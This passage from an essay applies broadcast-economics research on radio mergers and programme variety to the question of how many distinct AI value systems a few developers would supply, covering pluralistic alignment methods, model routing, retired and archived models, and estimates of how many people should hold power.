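AI developers can also charge their users, which most radio stations can't. Wildman and Owen's *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry* explains that when viewers pay, the programmes offered reflect how strongly people want them, but a monopolist will still tend to offer too little variety. Suppose a new variant would cost $20 million a year and be worth $30 million to the people who prefer it. If the developer can collect only $15 million in higher fees, it won't make the variant.

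### What happened when radio companies merged

Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, tested the idea on American radio. Before 1996, one company could own at most three or four stations in a local market. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 raised the limit to between five and eight, with the highest limits in the largest markets. Large markets could therefore consolidate more than small ones, for reasons unrelated to changes in local taste. Berry and Waldfogel compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997, using the number of programming formats, such as country or jazz, as their measure of variety:

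| Stations received in 1993 | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| 15 to 29 | −3.6 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| 30 or more | −9.0 | +1.2 | +4.2 |

The markets that lost the most owners gained the fewest stations but the most formats. In the main analysis, the loss of each owner added about 0.15 formats, so losing nine owners added about 1.4. Most of the growth in formats had some other cause, since even markets with hardly any mergers gained 2.7.

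Berry and Waldfogel's finding that mergers increased the number of formats per station held up in all of their checks, but their finding that mergers increased the total number of formats disappeared in several checks and reversed in one that allowed for earlier trends. The Federal Communications Commission, which classified formats differently, found that the number of formats grew by less in large markets after the Act.

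Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, avoided the problem of classification by comparing the songs that 1,094 music stations played between 1998 and 2001. When one company acquired two stations with the same format in the same city, it made their playlists less alike. But it also made them more like competitors' playlists, so total variety didn't rise, and the listeners it gained came from those competitors.

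Even if variety did rise, listeners gained little from it. *Effects of Mergers in Two-sided Markets* estimates the benefit of the extra variety at 0.3 percent of listeners' welfare.

The radio mergers are good evidence that having fewer owners doesn't always reduce variety, but they don't show what a monopolist would do. The average radio market still had about 15 owners in 1997, several times the number of companies now competing at the frontier of AI.

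Berry and Waldfogel also found that variety can keep competitors out. Two stations with the same owner in the same market had similar but not identical formats 28 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for stations in general. They think owners placed their stations close together to leave newcomers no profitable gap between them. A leading AI developer could do the same by selling a blunt version and a traditional version of its assistant, each close to the mainstream. Customers would have more choice, but a rival might no longer find enough unsatisfied customers to fund a new base model.

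### Many value systems from one base model

A developer can give one base model different values in several ways. It can post-train separate copies on different example answers, which changes their weights. It can keep the same weights and write different instructions for each version. Or it can let users choose the values, through a settings menu or by telling the model what they care about.

Researchers call the general aim *pluralistic alignment*. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes three versions of it, which we can illustrate with a question about assisted dying:

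- Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out the full range of reasonable answers.
- Under steerable pluralism, it answers from a perspective that someone has chosen, such as that of a Catholic hospital.
- Under distributional pluralism, its answers match the spread of opinion in a population. If 60 percent of people support legalisation, the model supports it 60 percent of the time.

Only steerable pluralism clearly produces several value systems, because a value system is a stable pattern of priorities. A model that always lists everyone's views still needs priorities of its own when it acts. One that picks a view at random each time may contradict itself from one day to the next.

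*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation to a single user's values as a form of steering. If every assistant took on its user's values, one lineage could have as many value systems as users. People differ from one another far more than today's leading models seem to, so this could greatly increase variety. Personalisation would be less useful for correcting mistakes, because an assistant that shares its user's values is unlikely to notice what is wrong with them.

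Base models seem to contain the raw material for this variety. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that they reflect the values of different countries better than post-trained models do. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that ordinary post-training mostly aims at people's average preferences. Training toward an average may remove some of the variety.

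Nelson Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried to restore variety through training, using a small Llama model and 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. He trained the model to give each answer with a probability equal to the share of the public that chose it. On one question, for example, 54 percent of people had called education spending a top priority and 34 percent had called it important but not a top priority, so the target probabilities for those answers were 54 and 34 percent. On questions the model had not seen in training, the average distance between its spread of answers and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. A simpler adjustment, which changed the randomness of all the model's answers by the same amount, reduced the distance only to 0.17.

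*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that picks out the values relevant to a situation and then steers the model's internal activity towards each in turn. Someone can add a new value without retraining the model.

Another approach is to send different questions to different models. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes having "judge" models rate thousands of other models on qualities such as accuracy, legality and ethics. A "router" would then use the ratings and the user's preferences to choose a model for each question. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which develops routers. Their system could let small developers reach customers who have never heard of them, so a single firm could deal with the public while models from many lineages answered the questions.

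Routing could also hide the variety it depends on. Suppose five models have different values and one judge rates them all on ethics. If the router always picks the highest-rated model, users will mostly see the values the judge rates highest. The five value systems would have an effect only if users chose the judge or could at least overrule it. Many of the specialist models also descend from the same few base models.

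### What developers allow

Developers currently let customers change much of a model's behaviour, within limits. OpenAI's published rules let businesses and users change a model's tone, persona and many of its default behaviours, but not a core set of safety rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is similar. A company can give Claude another name and personality, or have it argue one side of a debate, but can't use a persona to make it abandon its core principles. A user can ask for harsh feedback on a manuscript, which puts frankness ahead of kindness.

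Changes of this kind leave the model's higher priorities in place. A blunt Claude and a gentle Claude both follow a user's instructions within limits that Anthropic chose. If the limits are wrong, or if the model is too willing to follow instructions, both versions have the same flaw.

Some of these limits are reasonable, since a developer that sold every possible value system would have to sell some that lead a model to help people build weapons. Open-weight models have fewer enforceable limits, because their users can retrain them.

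### Variety that depends on one owner

The case for a single owner is strongest if Steiner's three formats correspond to three value systems with nothing in common. One developer that supplied all three in the proportions 78, 18 and 4 would then provide an effective number of about 1.6 value systems, by the measure used earlier, compared with 1 from three competitors that all served the majority. If the three value systems had a pairwise similarity of 0.9, the single developer's figure would drop to 1.04.

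The figure also depends on how many people switch from the default. If only one user in twenty switches, the effective number can't exceed 1.11, even if the alternatives share nothing with the default or each other. The search-engine experiment described earlier suggests that many people would keep the default.

A developer that follows demand will supply the values customers want, which may not include the ones that would expose a widespread mistake. In the slave-owning society imagined earlier, few customers would have paid for an abolitionist assistant. Competing companies have the same incentive to follow demand.

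Variants of one base model may also fail together. Quirke and colleagues support their proposal with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent judges is more reliable than any one of them, provided each is right more often than not. If three independent judges are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If all three share a base model and make exactly the same mistakes, their majority is right only 80 percent of the time. The accuracy of a majority of real variants would fall somewhere between these two figures, as would that of separate lineages trained on the same web pages.

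The owner can also withdraw a variant at any time. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because many people complained. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, which at ChatGPT's size was still hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons, but a company could just as easily remove a value system because a government objected to it or a new chief executive disliked it.

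Wildman and Owen distinguish the variety of programmes from the variety of people who decide what to broadcast. Steiner's monopolist offers varied programmes but makes all the decisions itself. For entertainment, the variety of programmes arguably matters most. A hedge against mistaken values in AI models also needs several independent decision-makers, because a single one could make the same change to every model.

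Wildman and Owen thought American merger rules would preserve enough independent owners, since regulators would almost certainly challenge a merger that left fewer than about six equal firms. But those rules can't stop a company from reaching the same position by growing on its own.

### Agents working alone

Giving a chatbot different values is easy when a person reads every answer and can object. But an agent that works alone for a week makes many decisions that nobody anticipated when writing its instructions. Suppose an animal charity tells its agent to put animal welfare first, and the agent then makes 1,000 decisions about suppliers, donors and schedules. If the instruction clearly applies to only 50 of them, the agent will probably make the other 950 using the priorities it got from ordinary training, as would a bank's agent running on the same model.

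The agent may also pass work to other copies of the model. If it doesn't pass on the charity's instruction, those copies will have the default values.

Post-training should last longer than an instruction, because it changes the weights and every copy inherits the change. But it may not carry over to new situations either. Jo found that training a model on one political topic affected its answers on another only to the extent that the topics were related. Training also had unexpected side effects. A model he trained to match people's answers to questions from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

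Jo's model was tiny by current standards, and a larger one might generalise better. The doubt also applies to separate lineages, since models often rank values differently when asked about them than when choosing what to do. A useful test would be to give several variants of one model the same long task, include value conflicts that their instructions didn't mention, and compare their actions with those of models from other lineages. If the variants acted differently in the conflicts their instructions covered but alike in the others, their variety would be mostly superficial.

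### Retired models and archived weights

If a lineage loses its market, its developer can keep the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express about future models.

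Keeping a model in service is more expensive. Anthropic said that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. It has still kept at least one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying customers after retiring it in January 2026.

An archived model's share of use is zero, so it adds nothing to the effective number of value systems. Archiving preserves the option of bringing the model's values back, but that option quickly loses much of its commercial value. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling thirteenfold a year, a model brought back after two years will compete with models that do the same work for less than 1 percent of its original cost. Better chips would lower the old model's costs too, but probably not by that much.

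Developers could get around this by training a new model on the old one's answers to moral dilemmas. That might pass on many of the old model's priorities, although the new model would belong partly to another lineage. But the archive might go unused if the surviving systems and their owners were satisfied with their own values. It also depends on Anthropic keeping its promise, whereas popular open-weight models survive on thousands of other people's computers.

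Preservation also requires a way to reach an audience. In 1972 the owner of WEFM, which had broadcast classical music in Chicago since 1940, agreed to sell it to a company that planned to play rock. Brenner describes how a group of listeners fought the sale in court for years. Under a 1977 settlement, the buyer gave money and WEFM's record library to two other Chicago stations to improve their classical programmes. The records remained useful because those stations already had transmitters and audiences.

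Archived models could have a modest influence in a similar way. Before adopting a new model for important work, a government could give the same dilemmas to it and to several retired models, then investigate where its choices differed from theirs. This would cost little and could expose a mistake that had developed gradually over several generations.

### Ten thousand people with power

Forethought's 2026 estimate that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million seems to imply that a handful of AI lineages would be far too few. The estimate comes from several simple models. In the main one, a few people are strongly committed to the correct values, a few rivals want the resources of distant galaxies for something incompatible, and everyone else cares little about what happens there. The value of the future is the share of those resources that goes to the committed people.

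Suppose one person in 10,000 is committed and one in 10,000 is a rival. The expected share of the possible value is then:

| Powerholders | Expected share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

Adding powerholders helps until the group is very likely to include a committed person or a rival. After that, the average stays at 50 percent because the two types are equally common.

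Whether a few developers could supply many value systems depends almost entirely on how rare committed people are, and Forethought's range is from one in four to one in a million. If committed people and rivals each made up a quarter of the population, five powerholders would be enough to achieve 97 percent of the maximum benefit.

Another model concerns goods that everyone values a little, such as preventing suffering far away. If each person values spending on such a good a thousandth as much as spending on their own projects, they gain from a deal to fund it together only if at least 1,000 people join. Forethought thinks the fraction could be as small as a millionth, in which case at least a million people would have to join.

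Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would destroy everything if they could. Adding such people to the main model lowers the best number to about 10,000. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do that much damage, and suspects the true best number is higher than the one its models produce. The models leave out fairness and assume that using twice the resources well is twice as good.

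Even if each of the 47 language-model developers the OECD counted had a separate lineage, the number of lineages would be less than half a percent of Forethought's lower figure. But Forethought counts people with power, not AI models, so 100,000 people who shared power would still count as 100,000 powerholders if they all used the same model. A company that offers 100,000 personality settings and can change all of them counts as one powerholder.

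The number of lineages matters most to Forethought's discussion of how powerful people reflect on their values. Forethought expects most of the benefit of disagreement among powerful people to come from increasing their number from one to between ten and a hundred. It also imagines people asking advanced AI systems to make the best case for every known value system. If everyone asked the same model, a blind spot in that model could weaken the same arguments for all of them. A second lineage would help if it didn't have the same blind spot.

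Forethought assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Copies of one model would differ far less, so if AI systems came to hold power themselves, a million copies of one model would be much closer to one powerholder than to a million.

A single lineage would be safest if many institutions controlled their own copies of it. Suppose 10,000 universities, companies, churches and governments each kept a copy of the same base model on their own computers and post-trained it themselves. No single decision could change or withdraw all the copies, although a flaw in the base model could still affect them all.
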